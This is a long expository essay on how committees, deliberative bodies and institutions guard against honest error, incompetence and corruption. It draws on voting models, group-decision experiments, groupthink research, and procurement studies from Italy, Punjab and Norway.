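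Sah thinks good ideas are often rejected when they are unfamiliar. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options, which became a foundation of modern finance, before one of them reversed its decision. When photocopying became feasible, almost every big office-equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market for it. Both ideas succeeded, however, and nobody collects the bad ideas that a second reviewer would have let through.

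Designers can also combine the two forms. Suppose a proposal passes if either of two separate pairs approves it, and a pair approves only if both its members do. If each member alone would pass 80 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones, as before, this arrangement passes 87 per cent of good proposals and 17 per cent of bad ones, so it does better on both counts. In theory, a designer could make an organisation as accurate as desired by adding more layers, provided its members do better than chance. Cost prevents this in practice, and so do shared mistakes, because the theory assumes that each layer errs independently.

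### When everyone makes the same mistake

The effect of shared error is easy to calculate for the committee of five. Suppose that in a fifth of cases all five members adopt the same judgement, perhaps because they rely on one adviser's summary, and that this judgement is exactly as accurate as one member's would have been. In the other cases they judge independently. Under unanimity, the chance of approving a bad proposal is now

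0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.062

instead of 0.002. Nearly all the bad proposals that pass do so because of the shared judgement. Good proposals pass slightly more often, 42 per cent of the time instead of 33, since a shared judgement spares them from having to convince five people separately. At β = 100 this is nowhere near enough, and the committee does best to refuse everything.

At β = 10 too, every threshold from one approval to five now scores below zero. Unanimity is no longer the best rule at any level of stakes, because a unanimous vote now favours a proposal by only 7 to 1 instead of 135 to 1. It may reflect just one judgement repeated five times. A vote of four to one still favours the proposal by 14 to 1, since the dissent shows that the members judged separately. A chair who hears no objection to a risky proposal might therefore ask where the members got their information before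 relying on their agreement. Making dissent a formal condition of approval would be unwise, because members would soon learn to stage it.

Enlarging the committee does not solve the problem, because the shared judgement alone lets through 6 per cent of bad proposals however many members there are. At β = 100, unanimity would be worthwhile only if the five members shared a judgement in fewer than about three cases in a thousand, or if the shared judgement approved about 1 per cent of bad proposals instead of 30. If the experts on a board all read the same safety report, a second team of testers with different methods would probably do more good than five extra board members.

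Real dependence between members is more complicated than this all-or-nothing version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models in which each member copies an opinion leader with some probability, and others in which members influence one another in pairs. Discussion gives members more evidence but also makes their judgements more alike.

### Why honest members may vote against their own evidence

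So far we have assumed that each member votes according to their own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) modeled jurors who also consider when their vote will matter. These jurors are not selfish, but under a unanimity rule their reasoning can lead to more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals.

This applies to the committee of five at β = 1 if errors are again independent and approval must be unanimous. A member whose evidence suggests that the proposal is bad has a pivotal vote only when the other four approve, because any other refusal would defeat the proposal anyway. If those four are voting on their own evidence, their approvals outweigh this member's contrary evidence by 14 to 1, so a member who wants the right outcome should approve. But every other member can reason in the same way, and if they all ignored unfavourable evidence, their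 approvals would give no information about the proposal.

In equilibrium, members with unfavourable evidence approve about half the time. The committee then passes 60 per cent of good proposals and 12.5 per cent of bad ones. If it required only four approvals and members voted just as strategically, it would pass 77 per cent of good proposals and 5.6 per cent of bad ones. Requiring the fifth approval thus more than doubles the rate of false approval. That rate rises towards 17 per cent as the committee grows.

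Sah and Stiglitz had also considered strategic members and concluded that those members would still vote on their evidence. But they compared only two strategies, voting with the evidence and voting against it. They excluded approving regardless of the evidence, arguing that a designer who could tell everyone how to vote would do better to shrink the committee. Members who choose their own votes cannot shrink the committee.

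The distortion depends on the stakes. At β = 100, odds of 14 to 1 are too low to justify approval, so a member with unfavourable evidence should refuse even if the other four approve. In this model, unanimity backfires when it is stricter than the members think the stakes justify. This is a danger for designers who hope to impose caution through a voting rule. If they choose unanimity because they put β at 100, but the members put it at 1, the committee approves bad proposals about fifty times as often as the designers expected.

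*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions, by majority or unanimous vote, with or without discussion first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Yet the groups wrongly convicted less often under unanimity than under majority rule. For groups that had no discussion, a model that allows for some randomness in how people choose could account for both results. Under unanimity, one stray vote to acquit is enough to block a conviction.

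Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, objects that real juries can talk before they vote and can end in a mistrial. If the model includes either feature, jurors do best to vote sincerely under some conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. The case against unanimity is therefore strongest for bodies whose members vote without conferring and whose refusals are final. For a board that discusses its cases and can send a proposal back for more tests, shared error is probably the more serious worry.

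### Why concentrated authority is volatile

Committees pool several judgements on one proposal. Institutions can also limit the damage from honest error by dividing authority, so that different people decide different matters. Sah compares a society's leaders to investment managers. If we pick managers at random and fund size doesn't affect returns, giving all the money to one manager yields the same average return as dividing it among several. But the return varies more, because all of it depends on one person's ability.

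Suppose a country's capital stands at 100, and a leader in sole charge is equally likely to raise or lower it by 20. If five leaders each control a fifth, and succeed or fail independently with the same odds, each raises or lowers the total by 4. The average outcome is 100 in both cases, but the total falls to 80 half the time under the single leader and only about 3 per cent of the time under the five, because all of them would have to fail.

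This hardly matters if losses are easy to make up, since good years cancel out bad ones. Sah argues that it matters a great deal when a society cannot easily recover from falling below some threshold. A country that loses its credit rating, for example, may have to abandon projects under way and pay heavily for loans for years. Suppose that falling to 80 causes a further loss of 50. The expected extra loss is 25 under one leader and about 1.6 under five, so central control would have to raise average performance by more than 23 points to compensate.

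Supporters of central control say that it raises the average through better coordination and economies of scale. Sah replies that coordination causes delays and depends on communication, which is fallible. Choosing the single leader on merit helps only as far as the selectors can recognise ability in advance. He also points to the record of developing countries after the Second World War. South Korea and Singapore grew fast under concentrated authority, but most developing countries had concentrated authority and most did badly. This fits his argument, though he gives no figures and the countries differed in many other ways.

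Volatility can also build up over generations of leaders. Sah and Stiglitz compare a two-person organisation in which the senior person chooses both successors with one in which each person chooses their own successor. The first organisation is more likely to end up with two competent people, and also with two incompetent ones. If the organisations do equally well on average, anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the second organisation.

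Dividing authority works only if the leaders make different mistakes and each leader's mistakes affect only their own share. If the five share a single judgement a fifth of the time, the chance that they all fail together rises from 3 to 12.5 per cent. If any one of them can harm everybody, the five form a polyarchy, and by the earlier figures a bad proposal gets through 83 per cent of the time. Dividing a national budget among ministries therefore reduces the risk of ruin, but giving five laboratories separate authority to release the same dangerous virus increases it.

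## When does a small deliberative body judge better than one person?

A small deliberative body, such as a board, jury or cabinet, is a group of roughly three to fifteen people who discuss a question before deciding it together. Discussion can help them in ways that counting votes cannot, partly because members can pool facts. On a board that approves AI models, one member may know that the testers spent an hour on each task and another that criminals would spend weeks. These facts are alarming only when somebody puts them together. Members can also test one another's arguments and catch simple slips, such as a misread column in a table.

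But discussion can also destroy the independence that makes majority voting work, for instance if the first speaker wins everyone over. Whether a group judges better than one person therefore depends on how much discussion adds and how much independence it removes.

### Groups and individuals at the same task

The economist Alan Blinder left his post as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve thinking that committees were slow to act. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested this by having students, mostly from Princeton, make the same decisions alone and in groups of five. In one experiment, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that was half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour, and the players had to say which. They started with 40 points, gained 60 for the right answer, and lost one for each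 draw they waited after the change. In the other, they set interest rates in a simulated economy and had to notice and correct for a hidden shock. Each experiment used 20 groups.

| | Alone | In a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Urn: average score | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| Urn: wrong colour | 15.7% | 10.7% |
| Economy: average score | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Economy: first rate change in the wrong direction | 15.7% | 9.5% |

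The groups needed no more data than individuals before they acted, though they probably took more time. They did about equally well under majority rule and unanimity. Once three or four members agreed, the others usually went along immediately, so requiring unanimity gave little extra protection.

The groups gained much less than Condorcet's theorem would predict. If five people each err 15.7 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them will be wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. These groups were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, probably because all five members saw the same draws or the same economic figures, so an unlucky run misled everyone. Even perfect play could not have averaged more than 89.25 in the urn game. Since nobody had private facts, the improvement must have come from better reasoning about shared evidence.

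Three Bank of England economists ran a similar interest-rate game with 170 students at the London School of Economics (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005, *Committees Versus Individuals*). The students formed 34 committees of five, and each committee set the rate at its members' median vote. The committees scored 68 on average, against 41 for people playing alone. Part of the gain came from outvoting bad players, some of whom did disastrously when they played alone. But the committees also beat their own middle-ranking members, so outvoting does not explain all of it.

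Discussion did not measurably improve the committees' scores. In half the committee rounds, members could see one another's votes but not speak, and they scored 69, compared with 67 when they could talk. Some committees used the discussion only to say which rate they wanted, without asking how the economy worked. Lombardelli and colleagues expect discussion to be more useful in real policymaking, which is far more complex than their game. The committees also did only slightly better than the best player in each, who averaged 65 alone. A designer who could identify that player in advance would lose little by putting them in sole charge, but it is hard to tell who the best player is before seeing the results.

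### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion ought to help most when members know different things. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every member read all the information about the candidates, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose A.

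In the other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two members received the same two. The researchers also split the bad points of one or both rivals among the members, which made those rivals look better than they were. Each group still had all the facts between its members, and the researchers had told the members that their information might differ. Only 18 per cent of 38 such groups chose A.

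Stasser and Titus explain this as a matter of sampling. A fact that four people know has four chances of coming up. Suppose each member mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact known to all four then comes up with probability

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

but a fact known to one member comes up with probability 0.3. In a group of eight the first figure rises to 0.94 and the second stays the same, so enlarging a group makes the imbalance worse. Members also tend to mention facts that favour the candidate they already prefer. Across the whole experiment, 47 groups began with one candidate ahead, and 43 of them chose that candidate. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, mention a simpler cause as well, which is that people may have more facts than they can remember.

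A long discussion is not necessarily a good one. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three chose between two professors, one of whom was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Stasser and Titus deliberately made the group's task hard by giving members facts that pointed away from the choice the full set supported. If each member's facts point the same way as the full set, a group can pool them badly and still choose well. But designers often recruit experts from different fields because each knows something the others do not, and this is when a group is most likely to miss the decisive fact.

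### Group polarisation

Discussion also tends to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. James Stoner observed one form of it, a "risky shift" towards bolder choices, in 1961. Lombardelli and colleagues give two explanations from this research. Members produce more arguments for the view most of them already hold, and people who want to compare well with their peers adopt stronger versions of it.

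In Stasser and Titus's study, discussion similarly strengthened the majority's initial judgement, whether it was good or bad. Among students who had read everything, support for A, the better choice, rose from 67 per cent before discussion to 85 per cent afterwards. In the groups whose information favoured B, support for B rose from 61 to 75 per cent.

Deliberation can justify a more extreme view. Suppose there are seven arguments for an option and four against, all equally strong. Three members all know the four arguments against and the same four in favour, and each also knows one in favour that the others don't, so each starts with a balance of five to four. If they share everything, they end with seven to four and are right to be more confident. If they only repeat the eight arguments they all knew, they have no reason to be more confident. A chair who notices confidence rising could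 ask which arguments were new to anyone.

### Groupthink as a hypothesis

The best-known account of bad group decisions is what the Yale psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, he wondered why President Kennedy's advisers accepted the CIA's poor plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. In a 1972 book he proposed that close-knit groups can come to value agreement above accuracy, especially if they are cut off from outsiders, lack methodical procedures and have a leader who promotes a favourite option. Members then censor their own doubts, shield the leader from bad news, feel invulnerable, consider few alternatives and ignore risks.

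Later tests support only parts of Janis's theory of groupthink. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies and found little evidence that cohesion, which Janis considered the most important cause, produces groupthink. In one of these studies, by Leana, members of the less cohesive groups held back more information. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that groups of strangers were best at solving a mystery when everyone had all the clues, but groups containing people who knew one another did better when the clues were divided among members. People may find it easier to share an odd piece of information with someone they know.

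The evidence on leaders is more consistent. In Leana's study, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's preferred solution if they heard it early, although members agreed with it less in private. *Testing the groupthink model* (Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser, 2001) also found that groups discussed fewer facts when the leader promoted a solution. Esser found some support for the claim about poor procedures as well.

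But in laboratory experiments, these faults in discussion did not reliably lead to worse decisions. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink. None supported the full sequence from causes to symptoms to a flawed process, and few experiments found that the decisions were worse. Groupthink is therefore a weak explanation for a board's failure. There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that leaders who announce their preference early hear fewer alternatives.

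### Kennedy's advisers in two crises

Janis contrasted the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Before the invasion, according to American Heritage, Kennedy held a series of unstructured meetings with senior officials and whoever else was around, then approved the CIA's plan to land 1,500 Cuban exiles. The invasion failed. When American planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba 18 months later, Kennedy set up a committee known as the ExComm. History in Pieces describes it as smaller than the full National Security Council and free to call in outside advisers. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles.

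The better process may not fully explain the better result. Esser describes a reanalysis by McCauley, who divided the missile crisis into two decisions. The group first settled quickly on a military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink. Within days, the same people carefully considered what form that response should take.

The committee also deserves only part of the credit for the settlement. *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) introduces transcripts of Kennedy's secret recordings. On 27 October Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador and reportedly assured him in private that American missiles would soon leave Turkey. The full ExComm had not chosen him to deliver the message. On the Bay of Pigs, documents and memoirs that became available later suggest that Kennedy judged his options mainly by the political damage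 they might do, and that the wish to keep the group united mattered less than Janis thought.

Even a perfect record in two cases could not show that the process made the difference. By 1962 Kennedy had more experience, faced a different problem, and was no longer relying on an agency to assess its own plan. Any of these changes could explain the result. Luck mattered as well. A missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba on 27 October, and if either side had escalated, historians might use the same meetings to illustrate how groups fail. Janis also chose both cases knowing how they had turned out.

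A fair test needs many decisions, including careful ones that ended badly and careless ones that ended well. Herek, Janis and Huth came closer to this by studying 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. According to Esser, they found that decisions with more procedural faults tended to have worse results for American interests and to increase international conflict. This is better evidence than a pair of cases, though writers probably dwell more on procedural faults when they describe a fiasco than when they describe a success.

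### Why more members may know less

Studying a proposal takes a member time, but everyone benefits from the better decision, so each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. The temptation grows with the size of the body. Suppose spending a weekend on the test report would make a member ten percentage points more accurate, and the other members are each right 60 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, the extra work matters only if the others split evenly, which happens 48 per cent of the time on a committee of three. The weekend therefore makes that committee 4.8 points more accurate. The same weekend adds 3.5 points on a committee of five, 1.6 on one of fifteen and about 0.1 on one of 101.

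A larger body can judge worse than a smaller one if its members each do less work. Five members who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach the right answer by majority vote 94 per cent of the time. Fifteen members who are each right only 65 per cent of the time reach it 89 per cent of the time. They would each need to be right about 70 per cent of the time to match the five.

In *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2020) study the best size for a committee whose members choose how much to learn and can be paid for it by the community. Members vote by simple majority without discussion. If the community can verify what each member spends on information and everyone shares the cost equally, the best size depends on how fast that cost rises with x, a member's accuracy above that of a coin toss. If the cost rises in proportion to x or x², a single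 decision-maker is best. If it rises with a higher power of x, more members are better, because informing several people moderately is cheaper than informing one person very well.

If nobody can verify the spending, payments have to depend on the votes, and the body needs at least three members. It should still be small, though in some versions this only means small compared with the whole population. The payments depend on the margin between the two options, which would be risky in a body whose members talk to each other. If wide margins paid well, members could earn the money by agreeing to vote alike.

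The best size for a committee depends on the assumptions. Gersbach and colleagues favor small committees, but they note that an earlier model by Persico, which also lets the designer change the voting threshold, does not lead to the same conclusion. They also cite a study that puts the best size for a monetary policy committee at five to nine members. In a later experiment, *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan found that groups of eight did very slightly better than groups of four. But a computer supplied the data, so nobody could save effort by leaving the research to others. A separate reason to add members is that a larger body may be harder to bribe.

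### Procedures for better discussion

A chair can have members write down their own estimates before the meeting, so that the first speaker cannot sway them, but this may not be enough. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, students recorded a private preference and listed every fact they could remember before they met, and most groups whose facts were split among the members still missed the best candidate. Those notes were for the researchers, however, and the students did not use them in the discussion. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, reports that people who try to recall facts before a meeting are more likely to mention the ones that only they know. A chair could go further and show everyone's list to the whole group.

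Another proposal is to assign a member to argue against the favoured option. The experiments here test this only indirectly, with mixed results. PsyBlog reports that groups whose members disagree share more of their private information. But when Stasser and Titus arranged for half of each group to lean towards B and half towards C, only two of 17 groups chose A. The seven groups with scattered facts that did choose A all began with at least two members who preferred it. Disagreement seems to help when the dissenters know something relevant, and appointing someone to object gives that person no new facts, though it might encourage a hesitant colleague to speak.

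Outside reviewers can bring facts that no member has, so they can correct errors that the whole group shares. Esser found only one laboratory study, by Moorhead and Montanari, of groups cut off from outsiders. The isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis had predicted. They consulted experts more often, which he had not predicted. The result modestly supports outside review.

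Written reasons make members answerable for what they decide. The closest evidence on their effect comes from two experiments on accountability by Kroon and colleagues, which Esser also reviews. In the first, groups whose members expected to answer for the decision found it harder to agree, but they shared influence more equally, took fewer risks and made better decisions. In the second, accountability made influence more equal in groups of men but not in groups of women. More caution is not always better, because a board that fears blame may refuse too much.

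With the figures used earlier, holding a second meeting raises the probability that a fact one member knows comes up at least once from 0.3 to 0.51. This assumes that members approach the second meeting afresh, which is unlikely if they have already announced a decision. In the missile crisis, the group returned to the question of how to act, but by then it had stopped asking whether to use force at all. A second meeting would probably help more if members treated the first decision as provisional and consulted someone new in between.

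Having the chair speak last is simpler and has the most consistent evidence behind it. It requires no extra resources and addresses the one part of Janis's theory that experiments have repeatedly supported.

### Which failures discussion reduces

Discussion mainly remedies honest error. It can catch slips and bring out facts that one person would have missed, but it does little to correct a mistake that every member shares. For example, five people who discuss a flawed test report may only become more confident in it.

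A small deliberative body helps less with incompetence. In the Bank of England experiment, only the two worst players in each committee improved significantly between the first and last rounds they played alone. While they were learning, the median vote limited the damage they could do. But the players were students who had all taken economics, and the game was simple enough to learn in an evening. If nobody on a board can interpret a safety test, the members have no relevant knowledge to pool.

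The experiments give no reason to expect discussion to prevent corruption. In the interest-rate games, all five members earned money from the same score, so nobody gained by misleading the group. A board member with shares in the company might gain a great deal by keeping quiet about a bad test result. Honest groups overlook facts that only one member knows so often that this silence would look ordinary. If members had to submit a written list of what they knew before the meeting started, a corrupt member would have to leave the result off the list, and an investigator might later be able to prove that the member had withheld it.

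## How do institutions guard against incompetence, and how much harm does it do?

Discussion cannot give a group knowledge that none of its members has. Institutions guard against such gaps mainly by selecting officials on merit, training them and giving them staff, consulting outside experts, and removing officials whose results are poor. All four depend on somebody recognising good judgement, which is difficult for people who lack it themselves.

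### Selection on merit

For more than two thousand years, until the early twentieth century, imperial China selected a very small group of powerful administrators by elaborate methods, including examinations that emperors sometimes supervised in person. Britain ruled its colonies through similar civil services, whose few members were rigorously selected and had wide powers. Sah, who describes both systems, thinks merit selection is obviously better than bribery or nepotism, but he doubts that it can do as much for a centralised society as its supporters hope.

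One reason is coaching. Once candidates understand a test, passing depends more on what they spend on preparation and less on their ability. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are able, and a new examination passes eight of them and nine of the other 90. Nearly half of those who pass are able. If coaching later gets 27 of the 90 through, that share falls to less than a quarter.

The qualities a test measures can also go out of date. Sah argues that selection systems change more slowly than the mix of abilities a society needs, partly through inertia and partly because nobody can fully foresee which abilities will matter. A central bank that spent decades recruiting experts on inflation may have nobody who understands a banking panic. Sah's partial answer is to have more decision-makers, who will probably cover a wider range of abilities. A small board can come closest to this by recruiting people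 with different backgrounds, but it then has to get them to share what they know.

Merit selection also depends on the selectors. When one manager chooses several successors, the number of good managers varies more, as in the two-person organisations compared earlier. Sah adds that this lowers average output if each extra good manager adds less than the one before. Suppose an organisation of two produces nothing without a good manager, 10 units with one and 15 with two. It produces 10 if it always has one good manager, but averages 7.5 if it has two half the time and none the other half, even though the average number of good managers is the same.

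### Training, staff and outside expertise

Training works best for gaps that someone can identify in advance, such as not knowing how to read a balance sheet. Staff can help when decision-makers are short of time. A board member with forty reports to read can ask an assistant to find the five that matter, but the assistant's judgement then determines what the member sees.

Consip, the purchasing agency that Italy's government set up in 2000, provides some evidence on outside expertise. It signs agreements that commit a supplier to deliver goods at a stated price to any public body that asks for them. Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, studied purchases that public bodies made without Consip. Because Consip entered different markets at different times, the researchers could compare price changes in markets it had entered with those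 in markets it had not. After Consip entered a market, bodies that still bought on their own paid 22 per cent less on average.

These buyers might have used Consip's offer as a threat in bargaining, or they might have learned from its published prices what the goods should cost. The threat works only while a Consip agreement is open, but buyers can still use what they learned after it expires. The prices they paid did not seem to change as agreements opened and closed, so Lotti and colleagues favour the second explanation. Most of the savings were on complex goods such as laptops and projectors, and most came from less competent buyers. The researchers suggest that competent buyers could already work out a plausible price for a laptop.

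Published prices therefore seem to have improved the decisions of weak buyers without anyone having to replace them. But some of the saving may have come from less corruption, because an inflated price looks suspicious beside a public one. A price is also unusually easy advice to follow, since even a buyer who knows nothing about laptops can see that €1,500 is more than €1,200. Advice on whether a bank is about to fail takes much more interpretation, and an official who does not understand banking may be unable to choose between advisers who disagree.

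Experience also seems to help. Lotti and colleagues found that bodies that had bought through Consip saved more when they later bought on their own. They may have learned from Consip how to buy well, but the bodies that chose to use it may also have been keener to save money.

### When removal rewards appearances

When selection and training have failed, institutions can remove officials whose results are poor, but the threat of removal can make an able official's decisions worse. Maskin and Tirole show this with a simple model in *The Politician and the Judge*.

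In each of two periods, an official chooses between two actions, only one of which is right for the public. The official knows which is right, while the public has only an opinion, and the popular action is right with probability p, which is at least one half. The official shares the public's aims with probability c and otherwise prefers the wrong action. After the first period, voters keep or replace the official before learning whether the first decision was right.

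The official values two things. One is the satisfaction, G, of taking the action they prefer and being remembered for it. The other is R, the pleasure of holding office. Officials have no further election to fear in the second period, so they do as they like and receive both. If d is the weight they give to the future compared with the present, they will take the popular action in the first period, whatever they know, when

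d(G + R) > G

Maskin and Tirole call this pandering. The first decision is then no better than the one the public would have made without an official, and voters learn nothing about the official from it. The table shows the expected number of right decisions out of two, first as a formula and then as a value when the popular action is right 60 per cent of the time and 80 per cent of officials share the public's aims.

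| Who decides | Formula | Right decisions out of two |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 2p | 1.20 |
| An official nobody can remove | 2c | 1.60 |
| A removable official who panders | p + c | 1.40 |
| A removable official who does not pander | c[1 + c + 2p(1 − c)] | 1.63 |

With these figures, making officials removable reduces the number of right decisions by 0.2 if they pander and increases it by only 0.03 if they do not. The gain is small because voters have little evidence about officials' aims. They sensibly remove anyone who took the unpopular action, since 73 per cent of those officials share the public's aims, compared with 80 per cent of possible replacements. But almost three-quarters of the officials they remove shared the public's aims and had made the right decision. If only 60 per cent of officials shared the public's aims, pandering would not reduce the number of right decisions,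 because officials acting on their own preferences would be right no more often than public opinion.

The threat of removal also discourages officials from finding things out. Suppose an official has to do costly research to learn which action is right. The research is useful only if it shows that the popular action is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.6 and G is 100, a well-motivated official whom nobody can remove will do research that costs up to 40. A removable official who acts on such a finding loses the job, so if keeping the job is worth 70, the research is worthwhile only if it costs less than 12. If the information were free, this official would not pander at all. Maskin and Tirole conclude that highly technical decisions are best left to officials whom voters cannot remove. They also expect politicians to spend money finding out what the public already believes.

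All the officials in Maskin and Tirole's model can discover the right answer, so elections screen them for bad motives and not for incompetence. Maskin and Tirole mention a related model by Canes-Wrone and colleagues, in which officials differ in the quality of their information and try to appear talented. Evidence from American states suggests that elections change decisions. Workers file more employment-discrimination charges in states where judges face re-election, which Besley and Payne attribute to more generous awards by elected judges. Besley and Coate found that consumers pay less for electricity in states that elect their regulators. Both patterns are consistent with pandering, but elected officials may instead have served the public better.

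Much depends on how soon the results of a decision become known. Maskin and Tirole find that even officials who care most about keeping their jobs will choose correctly when voters are likely enough to learn before the election whether the decision was right. If a mayor resurfaces a road badly, voters will probably notice the potholes before the next election, but a finance minister who weakens bank supervision may have retired by the time a bank fails. Where results come slowly, an institution could instead have specialists review the evidence and reasoning behind a decision, but they would need to be able to recognise a good decision that is unpopular.

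Removal also has a more ordinary drawback, because new officials must learn the job. Frequent replacement limits the damage any one bad official can do, but it leaves more of the work to beginners.

### How much waste is due to incompetence?

Bandiera and colleagues classed 83 per cent of Italy's purchasing waste as passive, partly by studying the use of Consip, an agency that bribed officials would have had reason to avoid. Passive waste includes the cost of red tape as well as incompetence, and a skilled buyer who has to follow a slow procedure may overpay as much as an unskilled one. On their estimate, incompetence could therefore account for at most 83 per cent of the waste. Some of the passive waste may even have come from rules meant to prevent bribery.

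Central government bodies paid the highest prices and were more likely than others to buy from Consip. But from 2000 to 2002 only they were obliged to use the agency, which Lotti and colleagues suggest may explain why they bought more from it. If so, their purchases are weaker evidence of whether their officials had anything to hide. But a body could avoid the obligation by declaring that Consip's goods did not meet its needs, and a bribed official could presumably have made that declaration.

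Lotti and colleagues also revised the original study's estimate that bodies buying through Consip saved 28 per cent compared with those buying elsewhere. Consip's published prices had lowered what the other bodies paid, and allowing for this raised the estimated saving to 37 per cent. Taking account of brands then reduced it to 20 per cent, so some of the apparent overpayment may have bought better products. This revision concerns the saving from central purchasing and does not give a new figure for the 83 per cent.

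*Green Waste* (Gaarder, Grindaker and colleagues, 2026), a study of a different kind of spending, points the other way. It found that a large Norwegian programme that subsidises projects to cut carbon emissions could have achieved the same cuts for less than half the cost. A comparison of each project's expected and actual cuts showed why: the decision-maker could tell in advance which projects would cut emissions most, but was unwilling to choose them.

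More expertise would have done little to improve the Norwegian programme. Whether its problem was corruption depends on the programme's purpose. Spreading grants across many regions or industries might be a legitimate public aim, but rewarding political friends would not be. Together, the Italian and Norwegian studies suggest that the share of waste due to incompetence varies a great deal between institutions, so a designer should not assume that it is 83 per cent everywhere.

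### How rules against corruption can disable able officials

Anti-corruption rules usually work by reducing an official's discretion, for example by requiring someone else to approve each purchase. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat tested what happens when officials get some of that discretion back. They worked with the government of Punjab, in Pakistan, and 600 officers who bought everyday supplies for public offices. Government accountants normally had to approve these purchases. The researchers gave one group of officers cash they could spend without prior approval, and limited the documents the accountants could demand from them. They offered a second group bonuses for good performance, and a third group both the bonuses and the extra discretion.

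Discretion alone reduced prices by about 9 per cent without lowering quality. The effect was larger where the accountants tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall but helped where the accountants approved purchases promptly, probably because a bonus cannot improve an officer's buying when somebody else is holding it up. The officers had evidently been able to buy more cheaply all along, though a survey of prices before the experiment could easily have made them look incompetent.

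The experiment does not show that approval is useless everywhere. *Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (Bosio, Djankov and colleagues, 2022) compared purchasing rules in 187 countries. The researchers asked more than 1,200 lawyers, builders and officials about an imaginary $2.5 million contract to resurface 20 kilometres of road. The questions covered what the law required, what officials actually did, and how common bribery, delays and poor work were. As an outside check, the researchers compared the answers with night-time driving speeds from Google Maps.

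Overall, countries with stricter laws did not have better results. Stricter laws went with better results where the public sector had low capacity, but with worse results where it had high capacity. Officials in high-capacity countries also tended to be stricter in practice than the law required, for instance by publishing more information.

Bosio and colleagues explain the difference with a model of two builders competing for a road contract, an insider who can pay bribes and an outsider who cannot. Under a strict rule, the official must accept the lower bid, however bad the builder's work is. Under discretion, the official may exclude a builder for poor quality. No court can check quality, so a corrupt official can take a bribe from the insider and exclude a better outsider. Suppose excluding a bad builder saves $300,000 in repairs, while excluding a good one for a bribe costs $600,000.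 If every honest official does the first and every corrupt official does the second, discretion is better than the rule as long as fewer than one official in three is corrupt.

This is a good account of how a rule against bribery can constrain an honest expert. But "capacity" in the model has more to do with motives than with skill. Every official can tell a good builder from a bad one, and officials in high-capacity countries care more about the public and less about bribes. In the data, education is used as a stand-in for capacity. The model therefore leaves out both Bentham's able and corrupt official, who would use discretion skilfully for private gain, and the honest official who cannot judge builders. For the honest official, accepting the lower bid may work better than guessing, so a rule against corruption can sometimes also guard against incompetence.

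The survey cannot establish that strict laws caused the differences. A country may pass strict laws because its purchasing is already corrupt, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. Bosio and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the outside sources of variation that other studies have used to isolate cause and effect. The Punjab experiment is stronger causal evidence, but it covers one province and ordinary supplies. Discretion can also do serious harm. Lotti and colleagues note that emergency rules during the COVID-19 pandemic gave officials more discretion and allowed widespread abuse.

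A designer might therefore loosen rules where officials have shown they can judge quality and someone can check their prices afterwards. Loosening rules merely because officials complain is riskier, since honest and corrupt officials both have reason to complain.

### Why everyday purchases are a weak guide to rare decisions

Thousands of officials buy similar things, but few decisions closely resemble going to war, rescuing a bank or approving a new kind of reactor. This limits how far the results above apply to the most powerful decision-makers.

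Average waste is also a poor guide to extreme losses. Suppose a government's ordinary purchases waste 100 units in a year, of which 83 are passive waste and 17 are associated with bribes. One further loss of 500 would reduce the passive share of the total to 14 per cent if it came from a corrupt decision, or raise it to 97 per cent if it came from an incompetent one. A single event can therefore determine which failure did more harm over a decade, and we could not tell from the records of ordinary purchases which kind to expect.

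Large contracts may also attract more corruption than small ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that more than half of the foreign bribery cases it examined involved public contracts. Many were in industries such as mining, oil and construction, where contracts can be very large. The OECD also cites research showing that bribery can raise prices to the most a government is willing to pay.

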